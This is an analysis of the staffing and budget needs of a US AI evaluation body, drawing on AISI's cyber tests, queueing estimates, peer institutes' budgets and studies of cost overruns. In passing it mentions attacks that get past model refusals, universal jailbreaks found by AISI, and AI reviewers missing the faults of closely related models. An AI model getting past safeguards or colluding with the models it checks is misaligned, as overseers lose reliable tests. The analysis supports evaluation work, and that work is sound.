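AISI's cyber tests in 2026 support the shorter estimates of how long a test stays useful. By July GPT-5.6 Sol was completing AISI's 32-step network attack in most attempts. It never solved Zero Energy, a cyber range that took five months to build, but by mid-November two newer OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. If a test stays useful for less time than it took to build, evaluators need to start building its replacement before they begin using it.

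Developers are also introducing new tests. Anthropic reported five tests of cyber ability for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, two of them new. It did not say that the new tests replaced old ones, but each new test takes work to build, run and interpret.

Cyber ability may be an extreme case. SecureBio's virology questions can still distinguish stronger models, because GPT-5.6 Sol answered only a little over half of them correctly. In tests of safeguards, the list of forbidden requests can probably stay the same for years, but the attacks that get past a model's refusals change as developers block them.

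A beaten suite also remains somewhat useful for testing weaker models, and evaluators can reuse its parts. For example, adding active defenders to Zero Energy would make it harder without requiring a new network. If reuse cut the rebuilding effort from 150 staff-weeks to 75, replacing a suite every year would take no more work per year than the table shows for replacing one every two years.

Still, the assumption that tests stay useful for many years looks wrong for cyber tests. It could be right for the software that runs the tests and for some biology questions, so an estimate should give each suite its own expected life. The institute's 70 people for building evaluations and writing standards might be enough for the first wave, but CAISI could not safely plan to move most of the builders to other work afterwards.

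Doubling releases may affect the rebuilding part of the formula as well as the testing part, depending on why releases increased. If developers release twice as many minor updates, the test suites last as long as before, but if they release more often because their models are improving faster, the suites need replacing sooner. 新智元 attributes the faster cadence partly to AI's growing role in AI research, citing an Anthropic report that the share of such work Claude could lead on its own rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If that explanation is right, a budget should let rebuilding grow along with releases.

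### When releases arrive together

Annual averages understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. In the invented example, full tests need an average of 27 FTE. But if three models arrive together and each needs 60 staff-weeks of testing within three weeks, the body needs 60 people working on full tests at once.

Such clusters are common. 新智元 reports that four models appeared within two days in September 2026: xAI's Grok 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Four Chinese developers released flagships in the week before the Lunar New Year, and another group of four did so between 20 and 24 April. Developers respond to one another and to the same holidays, so their releases probably cluster more than they would by chance. LM Market Cap's broad count also varies widely, with 37 releases in its latest 30 days, 30% fewer than in the previous 30.

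Even releases spread at random would cause delays. Suppose that 20 models a year arrive at random times and the whole team tests them one by one. If one test takes *S* weeks and the team is busy for a share *ρ* of its time, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from a model's arrival to its result:

*T* = *S* + *ρS* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

The last term is the wait before testing begins. It grows very quickly as the team approaches full use.

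| People available for full tests | Share of time busy | Average weeks from arrival to result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91% | 14.2 |
| 36 | 76% | 5.0 |
| 45 | 61% | 2.8 |
| 60 | 45% | 1.7 |

A team of 27 people, enough to meet the average requirement, would have no slack, and its queue would tend to keep growing. Delivering results in under three weeks on average would take about 45 people. The model is crude, since 45 people can't all work efficiently on one evaluation and some test runs take days regardless of staffing, but these problems would mostly make the delays longer than it estimates.

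The extra people could do other work between tests. If the 20 who rebuild suites could join full tests when several models arrived, the body would have about 47 people available without hiring anyone else, but the rebuilding would fall behind in busy periods. Staff are also only partly interchangeable, because a network specialist can't take over a virology test.

Earlier access to models would also reduce the staff needed. If developers supplied the three models five weeks before the deadline instead of three weeks, the peak would fall from 60 people to 36. A confidential calendar of planned releases would help too, even if the dates often changed, because the body could finish other work or book contractors before a busy month. Neither measure costs the government much, but both depend on developers' cooperation or a legal requirement.

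### What happens when a test is late

OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI a legal deadline. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff, equipment or "bandwidth", the developer could release the model without penalty. Even if CAISI finished on time, it could recommend changes but not block the release.

Khan's main objection is that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. In the invented example, the law would require three simultaneous evaluations, which need 180 staff-weeks, but the budget would pay for only 27 people, who could supply 81. They could finish testing one model and do about a third of the work on the next, leaving the last untested, or do 45% of the work on each of the three.

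The deadline could also lower the quality of the tests that CAISI did finish. Managers under pressure might drop repeated runs or elicitation, which are easy to cut without reducing the number of models tested. CAISI could end up screening models instead of fully evaluating them while still officially meeting its deadline. Developers would also have some incentive to release models when CAISI was busy, though competition probably affects their timing much more.

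OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a time limit. Without one, an underfunded agency could hold up a harmless model for months, and officials could use delay as an unofficial veto. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government gatekeeper is a legitimate aim. OpenAI also says the requirement should begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. That condition would reduce the risk in the first years, but it would not help if releases later grew faster than the budget.

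Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the workload or replacing the automatic release with a time-limited extension. The 27 people could finish all three models with less than four extra weeks if no others arrived. An extension can therefore handle an occasional cluster of models, but if the average workload exceeds capacity, each extension delays the next test.

A law that let the government block releases would change who is hurt by a shortage of evaluators. Khan notes that Anthropic has proposed testing modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. If models had to wait for their results, a shortage would delay releases instead of leaving models untested. Developers would then have a strong reason to support a larger evaluation budget, but also to press for easier tests.

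Khan also thinks that, with the $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act, the cost of scarce experts and classified computing facilities would limit evaluations more than raw computing power would. A shortage of either would make the deadline harder to meet. Congress could help by specifying in the same law how many evaluations the money should cover.

### How drug regulators adjust for workload

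The US Food and Drug Administration formally links its funding to expected work. Drug companies pay user fees that finance much of its review of new medicines. Each year the agency calculates whether a growing workload requires it to collect more, and it calls this the capacity planning adjustment.

The agency first forecasts how many submissions of each kind it will receive. It uses records of how staff spent their time on past submissions to convert the forecast into FTE, and compares that number with the staff it has. Managers then reduce the difference if the agency could not hire or use so many people within the year. Finally, the agency multiplies the remaining FTE by their fully loaded cost. In short:

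adjustment = the smaller of (FTE needed − FTE available) and (FTE the agency can add) × fully loaded cost per FTE

If the hypothetical evaluation body expected to run 25% more tests, it would need to increase its testing staff from 36 to 45 FTE. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $351,360 per person, the nine additional staff would add $3.2 million to the estimate. If the body could hire only six people that year, the increase would be $2.1 million.

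The limit on hiring makes the method more realistic than multiplying the forecast by a price. It also means the adjustment may not close the gap, in which case an evaluation body would have to use contractors, run partial tests or delay some of the work.

The forecasting would transfer less well. A new drug goes through years of human trials before the company applies for approval, so the agency can predict much of its future workload. Its standard review also takes months, which smooths out short-term clusters of applications. An AI evaluator may get only a few weeks' notice. Drug law also defines the kinds of submission, whereas nobody has settled which AI updates need a test.

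Hours spent on past evaluations are also a less reliable guide for AI. If a cyber evaluation took 500 hours last year, a more capable model may need longer runs, a new cyber range and stricter containment this year, although better software may reduce the time spent reading transcripts. An evaluator would have to update its figures at least once a year, and probably after every major change in its tests.

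CAISI could immediately start logging staff hours by model, risk and task, which would give it real values for the formula within a year or so. Funding the forecast workload is harder, because CAISI depends on appropriations and can't raise a fee when its forecast rises. Congress could provide a base amount plus a reserve that CAISI could spend only if the number of qualifying models passed a stated level.

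### How much work a body can avoid

Automation could save the most, because testing and rebuilding are both mostly staff time. Suppose software did half the hours of work in full and partial tests, and staff spent a fifth of the time saved checking the software. Testing work would fall by 40%, from 36 FTE to 22. Rebuilding and fixed work would stay the same, so the body's total staff would fall from 72 people to 57.

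If releases then doubled, it would need 79 people, so automation on that scale would offset most of the growth. Automating the construction of new suites as well would help more, although AISI found that software was poor at creating realistic company networks.

OpenAI's proposal encourages assessors to use AI in their reviews, but an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the model it examines, especially if the two are closely related. Evaluators can limit this risk by using models from different developers, planting known faults in some transcripts and having people read a random sample. The assumption that checking takes only a fifth of the saved time may be too optimistic at first, when staff don't yet know where the software fails.

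Partial retesting can reduce costs without new technology. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had stronger cyber abilities than Opus 4.8 but weaker ones than Mythos 5. Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed users to search source code for vulnerabilities. An evaluator that had already tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could check the claim that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, then concentrate on the changed safeguard.

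Replacing five of the 20 full tests with partial ones would save 250 staff-weeks, almost six FTE. The evaluator could also start every model with a partial test and run a full test only when the results were worrying. If a share *q* of models needed a full test, and none of the partial work could be reused, the average effort would be 10 + 60*q* staff-weeks per model. That is less than the 60 staff-weeks for a full test as long as *q* is below 83%.

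The main risk of this approach is that a partial test chosen from the developer's description will tend to miss changes the developer did not notice or mention. Fully testing a few apparently minor updates, picked at random, would show how often this happens. With 40 such updates a year, fully testing two would add 100 staff-weeks, or a little over two FTE, which is a modest amount of work to check whether the partial tests are reliable.

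Countries could also share the work. DSIT describes Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, as an international reference point, and other bodies can use it without paying to develop their own. If two bodies needed the same six new suites a year and each built three, each would save up to 450 staff-weeks, or ten FTE, minus the time spent coordinating. Suites built on secret weapons data would be harder to share.

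Sharing results could save more work than sharing test suites, but it requires each government to trust the other's work. Open-weight models are the easiest to start with because neither CAISI nor AISI needs the developer's permission to test them. Chinese developers are releasing flagship models at a rate of about 39 a year. CAISI and AISI could divide the partial tests of these models, saving about four FTE each, and then both fully test the few that looked most dangerous.

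For closed American models, the September 2026 dispute over AISI's access shows the risk of relying entirely on a partner. A body that had given up its own cyber team because another country's was better would have had no results during those 17 days. Some duplication is also useful because two teams with different methods can catch each other's mistakes. Using joint work to cover more models is therefore safer than using it to cut specialists a country would need if cooperation stopped.

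## Inferring a budget from similar organisations

Britain already runs a body that does most of what the Institute for Progress wants CAISI to do. An estimator can therefore start from AISI's budget instead of a list of tasks. This is estimation by analogy, and it takes three steps:

1. Choose a peer, meaning an organisation that does similar work.
2. Choose a scale, meaning a quantity such as staff or models tested that explains why one body should cost more than another.
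3. Adjust for differences in duties, pay and outside help.

As a formula:

budget = peer's budget × (own quantity ÷ peer's quantity) + adjustments

The method is quick, and it includes costs that planners forget, because the peer organisation has had to pay for them. Its weakness is that the estimate depends on how you scale the peer's budget. AISI's budget can support an American figure of $92 million or $850 million, depending on the scale used.

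The peer also has to do comparable work. The Institute for Progress notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter and a little less than the War Department spends in an hour. Those comparisons show that the country could afford the centre, but they don't help estimate what testing a model costs. The Federation of American Scientists lists the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which costs $200 million to $300 million a year to operate. That is closer, but a national supercomputing centre is far too large a comparison because CAISI+ would need at most a few hundred advanced chips. AISI is the best match because it tests the same models for the same risks.

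### What AISI receives

DSIT (2026) told Parliament in a February memorandum that AISI's research and development budget for the year to March 2026 was £69.0 million. That was £3.0 million more than the initial allocation, which matches the £66 million per financial year that AISI advertises on its website. At $1.33 to the pound, the rate used in this section, £69 million is about $92 million.

The £69 million is AISI's budget, not a record of its spending, and DSIT cautions that its research figures are not firm commitments. Other budgets in the same table changed substantially during the year. The Office for Life Sciences' budget fell from £129 million to £22.3 million, partly because DSIT transferred money to other bodies, and a £95 million payment for the Met Office's supercomputer was delayed until the following year. AISI's budget changed by less than 5%, so £69 million is a reasonable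 guide to what it spent, though not a substitute for audited accounts.

The same table shows no research spending by AISI in the previous year. DSIT explains that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", although the institute had been testing models since late 2023. The zero probably reflects a change in how the department recorded the money, so the table is not a sound basis for calculating AISI's growth.

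The often-quoted £100 million is start-up money that the government announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. Treating it as an annual budget overstates AISI's yearly funding by 45%.

Future funding is harder to estimate. The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government treats research as capital spending, which the review set for the four years to March 2030. An even split would give AISI £60 million a year, less than it had in 2025–26. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million on 24 October, without specifying a period. This would raise AISI's annual funding to £90 million ($120 million) if spread over all four years, or to £100 million ($133 million) in each of the last three years if spread over only those.

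The staff figures are less complete. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) puts AISI's technical staff at over 100, and AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. If it had one support post for every six technical ones, the low end of the range that the Institute for Progress considers typical of AISI and METR, it would employ about 117 people at roughly $784,000 each. If it employed 200, the cost would be $459,000 each, close to the $456,000 in the Institute for Progress's model. A cost per person taken from AISI is therefore of little use without a reliable total headcount. The cost per technical employee is more certain, at no more than about $918,000.

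AISI is also changing departments. The government broke up DSIT in July 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told the House of Lords AISI would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 30 November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, so either the transfer was unfinished or the page was out of date. AISI's spending will probably appear in another department's accounts from now on, perhaps with different rules about which overheads count.

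### Three ratios from one peer

Commentators have put CAISI's funding at one-tenth, one-eighth and about one-sixth of AISI's. Their disagreement is mostly about which money to count.

| Source | Ratio | CAISI's money | AISI's money implied by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Roughly one-tenth | $10 million | About $100 million |
| Associated Press | About one-eighth | $10 million | About $80 million (£60 million) |
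| Transformer | Just over one-sixth | About $15 million | Just under $90 million (£67 million) |

The Federation of American Scientists lists $10 million a year for CAISI and "initial funding" of £100 million for AISI, which it converts to $125 million. The ratio is 1 to 12.5. The memo's "one-tenth" may come from other figures, but if it comes from these, it compares one year of CAISI's funding with the money used to start AISI.

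The Associated Press used the same $10 million in the story ABC News carried in November. Its ratio fits an AISI budget of £60 million, the yearly average from the Spending Review before the extra £120 million. Transformer counted half of CAISI's two-year loan, and its ratio fits the £66 million on AISI's website.

The Institute for Progress also includes the loan, but notes that it was meant for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and developing good practice, which is a narrower set of tasks than CAISI now has. Those tasks are close to what an evaluation budget should cover, so the loan belongs in a comparison of what the two bodies could do in 2026.

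Based on DSIT's figure of £69 million for AISI, CAISI had about one-ninth of AISI's money without the loan and one-sixth with it. If Congress granted the $27 million the administration requested, and AISI received £90 million to £100 million, CAISI would have between one-fifth and one-quarter of AISI's money. CAISI's funding would have risen sharply, but the gap in dollars would still have widened.

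According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the gap in funding is proportionally larger. AISI therefore has up to twice as much money per person, which it can spend on contractors, computing, grants or pay.

### Where the $850 million comes from

The Institute for Progress proposed spending $84 million. It argued that this was modest because the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same fraction of its total government budget to evaluation as Britain does.

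The calculation needs three inputs:

American equivalent = AISI's budget ÷ British government spending × American government spending

The institute published its result without the two government spending totals it used, but likely values reproduce it. US federal spending is about $7.4 trillion a year, and DIGIT, a technology news site, reported a "£600bn budget" for Britain at the 2025 Spending Review. AISI's £69 million is 0.0115% of £600 billion, and the same share of $7.4 trillion is $851 million.

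The institute may have used other inputs. If it used these, the comparison is faulty, because the two totals cover different things. The £600 billion is roughly what British departments spend under limits set in advance. It leaves out most pensions, benefits and debt interest. The $7.4 trillion includes all three. Total British public spending is about £1.35 trillion, and the choice of total changes the result a great deal:

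| British total | American total | American equivalent of AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental, £600 billion | All federal, $7.4 trillion | $851 million |
| All public, £1.35 trillion | All federal, $7.4 trillion | $378 million |
| Departmental, £600 billion | Federal spending that Congress sets each year, about $1.9 trillion | $219 million |

None of these pairs matches perfectly. Britain's total includes schools and local policing, which American states and cities mostly pay for, so $378 million is somewhat low. The $219 million is also low, because British departmental spending includes the National Health Service, while the largest American health programmes fall outside the annual limits.

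Comparing total spending with AISI's 2025–26 budget therefore doesn't support the $850 million figure. To match it, AISI would need about £155 million a year, more than twice what it had. A budget of £100 million a year would correspond to only $548 million. AISI would exceed £155 million only if it received all of the new £120 million in a single year, on top of its usual £60 million.

### Which scale fits the work

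Even with corrected totals, it would be unclear why the budget should depend on government spending. If the United States doubled its pensions, this formula would increase the budget for testing AI models. To be useful, the formula has to scale with something that creates work for evaluators.

| Scale | American quantity relative to Britain's | Implied annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested, if both test the same number | 1 | $92 million |
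| Models tested, if the American body tests twice as many | 2 | $139 million |
| All public spending in Britain, all federal spending in the US | 4.1 | $378 million |
| Population | 4.9 | $450 million |
| GDP | 7.7 | $710 million |

The row for twice as many models raises the budget by 51%, the increase in staff in the invented workload example.

The number of models is the best of these scales, because evaluating a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra takes the same work in Britain as in the United States. A cyber range that takes five months to build in one country takes as long in the other, and someone in each has to read the same transcripts. If Britain had five times as many people, AISI would not need five times as many runs to estimate how often a model can break into a network.

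A larger country gains more from a good evaluation because it has more hospitals, banks and power stations to protect. This greater benefit doesn't make the same evaluation cost more, but it could justify paying for a more credible one, for example by adding human trials or attacking safeguards for longer. An estimator should price that extra work directly instead of scaling the whole budget by GDP.

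Some tasks do grow with the size of a government. CAISI has more agencies to brief than AISI, and more companies to work with. But even if a tenth of AISI's work grew in proportion to GDP and the rest stayed the same, an American version would cost $153 million, far less than $710 million.

Scaling a budget by the number of models tested can also give the wrong figure, because a body that tested more Chinese models might spend less on each. The method works only if both bodies test to a similar standard, or if the estimator counts full and partial tests separately.

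Scaling by staff can check a budget's cost per person but not its headcount. The Federation of American Scientists wants 80 to 150 technical staff for CAISI+. At AISI's $918,000 per technical employee, they would cost $73 million to $138 million a year, well inside the federation's own range of $67 million to $155 million. This supports the federation's cost per person, but an estimator has to go back to the tasks to judge whether 80 or 150 is the right number.

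### Other peers

Several other governments have evaluation bodies, and METR, a nonprofit, does similar work. Most of the figures below date from the bodies' early days, so some will be higher now.

| Body | Size, with date | Main difference from CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million at launch (2024); more than 125 staff (2025) | Enforces the EU's AI law and promotes AI use |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Puts much of its effort into funding research |
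| Japan AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff (2025) | Concentrates on guidance and coordination |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned for 2025 | Sits inside a state research institute |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million (announced 2025) | New, and set up to advise existing regulators |
| METR | $17 million in gifts (announced 2024) | Private, with a focus on what AI agents can do alone |

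The gap between AISI and the smaller institutes is too wide for an average to be useful. The Canadian institute's budget of C$10 million a year, about $7 million, is less than a tenth of AISI's, but the institute does a different and smaller job and can read what AISI publishes.

Canada also provides evidence against scaling budgets by GDP, because different peers should give similar estimates for the United States if GDP were the right scale. Scaling up AISI gives about $710 million, while scaling up the Canadian institute gives about $95 million. The two institutes differ in how much testing each government decided to do, which GDP doesn't capture.

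Most of the EU AI Office's staff work on law and policy, so its headcount is little help in estimating the staff needed for testing, even though the office looks like a closer match in size. METR does serious technical work, but it has no secret weapons data to protect, no ministers to brief and no duty to cover biology. An estimator could use AISI as the peer for a whole government body and METR for one part of it, such as the team that tests autonomous agents.

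### Adjusting for duties and pay

Besides testing models, AISI researches how to make AI systems controllable, studies their effects on society, develops free software and funds other people's research. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* described a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project. If AISI spent all of it in one year, it would be 7% of the budget. An estimate of the cost of testing alone should exclude the fund.

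Research is harder to separate from testing because some of it improves the tests, as when a tool for reading transcripts starts as a research project and is later used in every evaluation. DSIT gives one figure for AISI as a whole, so any split is a guess. If a third of the budget left after grants went on research that testing doesn't need, about £43 million ($57 million) would remain.

By contrast, CAISI's work on standards and international representation is a reason to set its budget higher than AISI's. The Institute for Progress put the cost of everything apart from building and running tests at about $22 million, though not all of that would be extra, because AISI also does some work of this kind.

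Pay needs a separate adjustment because the exchange rate doesn't reflect the difference between British and American salaries for AI specialists. Suppose AISI's technical staff earn £100,000 on average, or $133,000. The $195,200 that the Institute for Progress assumed for CAISI is 47% higher. If pay and benefits make up half of AISI's spending, paying American salaries would raise the total by about 23%. Computing and most software cost much the same in both countries, so they don't need this adjustment.

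### Help that the budget leaves out

A similar organisation's budget understates the cost of its work if others pay for part of it. AISI gets several kinds of outside help, which differ enormously in value.

Model usage has the smallest effect on the estimate. The suite of 50 long cyber tasks costs $84,000 per model, so running it on a dozen models a year would cost about $1 million at list prices, around 1% of AISI's budget. The estimate hardly changes if developers waive that bill. Their cooperation matters more because they can provide access that no customer can buy, such as versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests. An American body would need the same cooperation, and a larger budget would not replace it.

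Public computing could be worth far more. AISI advertises priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1 billion. It has priority in using them but doesn't own them, so an estimate of its budget should add only the value of the computing it uses. If £1 billion of equipment lasts five years and AISI uses 1% of it, that use is worth £2 million a year. At 10%, it is worth £20 million a year, which would add 29% to the budget.

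AISI also uses specialists from other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy and helped AISI rebuild its defences after the July incident. Five such specialists working full time would cost about $1.8 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate. AISI has also been a directorate of a large department, whose administration budget was £365 million in 2025–26. That budget may include some of the cost of AISI's lawyers, recruiters and office space, instead of the £69 million, which covers only research and development.

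CAISI has similar support, especially from the Energy Department, so an estimator should adjust only for differences in the support each body gets. If both can borrow a supercomputer, neither budget needs to include one. If CAISI would have to rent something AISI gets free, it needs a larger budget for the same work.

The largest recent gift went to a different body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The government announced the lab on 24 October, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. HM Treasury described the companies' share as "AI model credits". According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

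None of this belongs in AISI's budget, because the laboratory will be an independent nonprofit and its main purpose will not be to test whether AI models are dangerous. Its initial work is to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The same announcement also included £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure. The whole package, including AISI's £120 million, comes to £415 million of public money. Counting all of it as AI evaluation would overstate Britain's spending by a factor of more than three.

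Contributions in kind, such as this gift, can easily inflate a total. A credit saves the recipient money only if the recipient would otherwise have bought the service. At $84,000 per model, £100 million of credits would pay for running the 50-task suite on almost 1,600 models. No evaluation body tests that many, so most of the credits would be worth nothing to one. They may be worth close to their face value to a laboratory that searches for new vaccines, because it could use far more computing. The credits also cost the companies less than their face value if list prices include a profit.

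Depending on such gifts would also be awkward for an evaluator, because a developer that pays the running costs of the office testing its models can threaten to stop paying. This is less of a problem for the biosecurity laboratory, whose job is not to judge its donors' products.

Putting these adjustments together gives a range for an American body that does roughly AISI's amount of testing:

| Step | Low | High |
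|---|---|---|
| AISI's budget | $92 million | $92 million |
| Remove £5 million of grants | $85 million | $85 million |
| Remove research that testing could do without (a third, or none) | $57 million | $85 million |
| Add 23% for American pay | $70 million | $105 million |
| Add computing that AISI gets free (none, or £20 million) | $70 million | $132 million |
| Add other American duties (none, or $22 million) | $70 million | $154 million |

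The range happens to be similar to the federation's for CAISI+, but the two cover different work, since CAISI+ would run its own secure site. More than half of the range's width comes from not knowing how AISI divides its money between testing and research, or how much public computing it uses. AISI could resolve both uncertainties by publishing a breakdown, which would improve this estimate more than finding another similar organisation.

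### What was granted and what was needed

A peer's budget shows what a finance ministry agreed to pay, which may be too little for the work or, less often, too much. For example, before 24 October 2026 an estimate based on AISI's funding would have started from £69 million. Afterwards it could start from £90 million to £100 million, 30–45% more. The Treasury had decided that AI security deserved more money, but the work involved in testing a given model had not changed overnight.

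There are signs that AISI's earlier budget was tight. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* relays a warning that safety staff and investment in public institutions grow more slowly than private AI research. It also describes rigid promotion rules, and security clearances so slow that they keep some experts new to Britain out of classified discussions. If a body can't hire or clear the people it needs, its budget may look sufficient only because it has left work undone. AISI's nine-week pause in its riskiest cyber tests may be another sign, though AISI blamed that incident on its judgement about internet access, not on a lack of money.

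Comparing budgets is even less reliable when governments copy each other. If the US government bases CAISI's budget on AISI's, and other governments then base theirs on both, the budgets can be similar even though no one has worked out what the tests require.

Unlike a planned budget, AISI's budget can be judged against a record of results. With about £69 million a year and a little over 100 technical staff, AISI has negotiated access to the main developers' models, tested about a dozen models a year, found universal jailbreaks that the developers had missed, and built a range that one generation of models failed to solve and the next solved. This is good evidence that another government could do roughly the same work for roughly the same money, after adjusting for pay and borrowed help. AISI's spending also covers work that a bottom-up estimate could omit without anyone noticing, such as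 securing its test systems after they failed.

AISI's costs are evidence only for the kinds of work it has done. It has not fully evaluated 58 flagship models in a year, routinely inspected developers' internal records or run a site built to withstand attacks by hostile states. To budget for any of these, an estimator can start from AISI's cost for the part it already does, but has to estimate the rest by pricing the individual tasks.

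## How public cost estimates go wrong

Whether an estimator prices tasks or adjusts another organisation's budget, nobody can check the result until the money has been spent. Researchers in other fields have done such checks for decades, comparing estimates with final costs for thousands of roads, railways, dams and computer systems. Many of these projects cost more than planned, and a few cost many times more.

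A cost overrun is usually a percentage of the estimate, after removing inflation:

overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost

Nearly all of this evidence is about projects that end, such as building a bridge or installing a new payroll system. It is less useful for estimating the cost of running an office year after year, and most of an AI evaluation body's work is ongoing.

### Three causes of low estimates

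The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a task to take less time or money than similar tasks have taken. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979. People who make this mistake take what Kahneman later called an inside view. They think through the steps of the job at hand and neglect the record of similar jobs. An outside view starts from that record.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. In another experiment, students who had to connect their past experience with the current assignment lost most of this optimism, but remembering the past alone did little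 to reduce it. Observers who predicted how long other people would take did not share the optimism.

The students had little to gain from naming an early date, so people can be too optimistic without a motive to deceive. The experiments don't show how much of a large overrun comes from optimism, because professional estimators have records and reviewers that students lack.

Some sponsors deliberately underestimate costs, which researchers call strategic misrepresentation. A sponsor may know that its proposal would lose to rivals if it gave an honest figure, and that governments rarely cancel half-built projects such as railways. Sponsors are most tempted to do this when they benefit from approval and somebody else pays the overrun.

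Deception is hard to prove from cost data. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, argues that honest errors would centre on zero, with as many overestimates as underestimates. Of the dams in its data, 77% went over budget, and the average overrun was 96%. That rules out purely random error in the estimates as a whole, but either optimism or deception would produce this pattern.

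The way governments choose projects can also explain some cost overruns. Suppose two teams propose identical roads that will each cost £100 million. One team estimates £80 million and the other £120 million, so their estimates are right on average. The government builds the road with the lower estimate, and the records show a 25% overrun. Estimating errors would have to be very large for selection alone to produce an average overrun of 96%, but because of selection, a record of mostly overruns doesn't prove bias or lying.

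Costs also rise when a project changes after approval. A client may add a wing to a hospital, or a new safety law may require thicker walls. The estimate may still have been right for the original plan. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes a split between "evolution theorists", who blame such changes of scope, and "psycho strategists", who blame optimism and deception. The explanations overlap, since a planner who leaves out an obviously necessary wing has also made a poor estimate.

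The remedy depends on why the estimate was too low. Better data can correct honest optimism, but it will not stop someone who wants a low figure. Preventing that requires an independent reviewer or a sponsor who has to pay part of any overrun. If the scope changes, the government can require a new estimate and a new approval each time the plan grows.

### Overruns in transport projects

The best-known study of public works, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), covered 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, according to *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2013). Across all the projects, the average was 28%, and 86% went over budget.

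National records can look different. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5%, and 32% of the projects came in on budget or up to 20% below it. One tunnel, the first that the Netherlands bored instead of digging from above, cost 164% more than planned, and excluding it lowers the average to 14.6%.

### Information technology and the trouble with averages

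In information technology (IT), extreme cases matter far more. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies. The table gives the ratio of actual to estimated cost for the 4,677 projects where the data allowed a comparison. A ratio of 1.0 means that a project cost exactly what its planners expected.

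| Actual cost ÷ estimated cost | All projects | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4,677 | 1,748 | 2,759 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 280 | 280 | 240 |

The columns for private and public projects add up to less than the total because the sector of some projects is unknown.

The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But 495 projects, or 11%, cost more than twice their estimates. The largest percentage overrun was on a software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

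Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the projects above twice their estimates follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Among those projects, the share that exceeds *x* times the estimate is:

share = (*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3

By this formula, about 4% of all IT projects cost more than four times their estimates and about 1% cost more than ten times. The actual number above ten times was higher than the fitted curve predicts.

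The mean of 1.8 describes almost none of these projects. For a power law that starts at *x*₀ and has exponent *α*, the mean is:

mean = *x*₀ × (*α* − 1) ÷ (*α* − 2)

With the fitted values of 2 and 2.3, the projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. For the overall mean to be 1.8, the other 89% must have averaged about 1.0 times their estimates. Adding 80% to every budget would therefore give most projects far more than they needed and still leave the worst ones far short.

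The mean is also unstable. If the exponent were 2.5 instead of 2.3, the average in the tail would be 6, and if it were 2.1, the average would be 22. Both exponents are within the uncertainty of the fit. With an exponent between 2 and 3, the theoretical variance is infinite, so the usual margin of error for a mean is unreliable. For part of the upper tail, the best-fit exponent was below 2, which means the distribution has no finite mean. A sample mean then depends heavily on whether the sample includes a few disasters.

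A mean of ratios also gives the $1,500 job the same weight as a project costing hundreds of millions. That one job adds 0.06 to the average of all 4,677 projects. A finance ministry that pays for thousands of systems needs to know the average overrun, because that determines the total bill, but it should weight each project by its size. Someone budgeting for a single system needs to know how likely overruns of different sizes are.

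Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the extreme cases to connections between the parts of a system. If a database fails to work with the payment software, engineers may have to change both, and then everything else that uses them. A computer simulation of such chain reactions produced the same kind of distribution, which makes the explanation plausible, though other mechanisms can also produce power laws.

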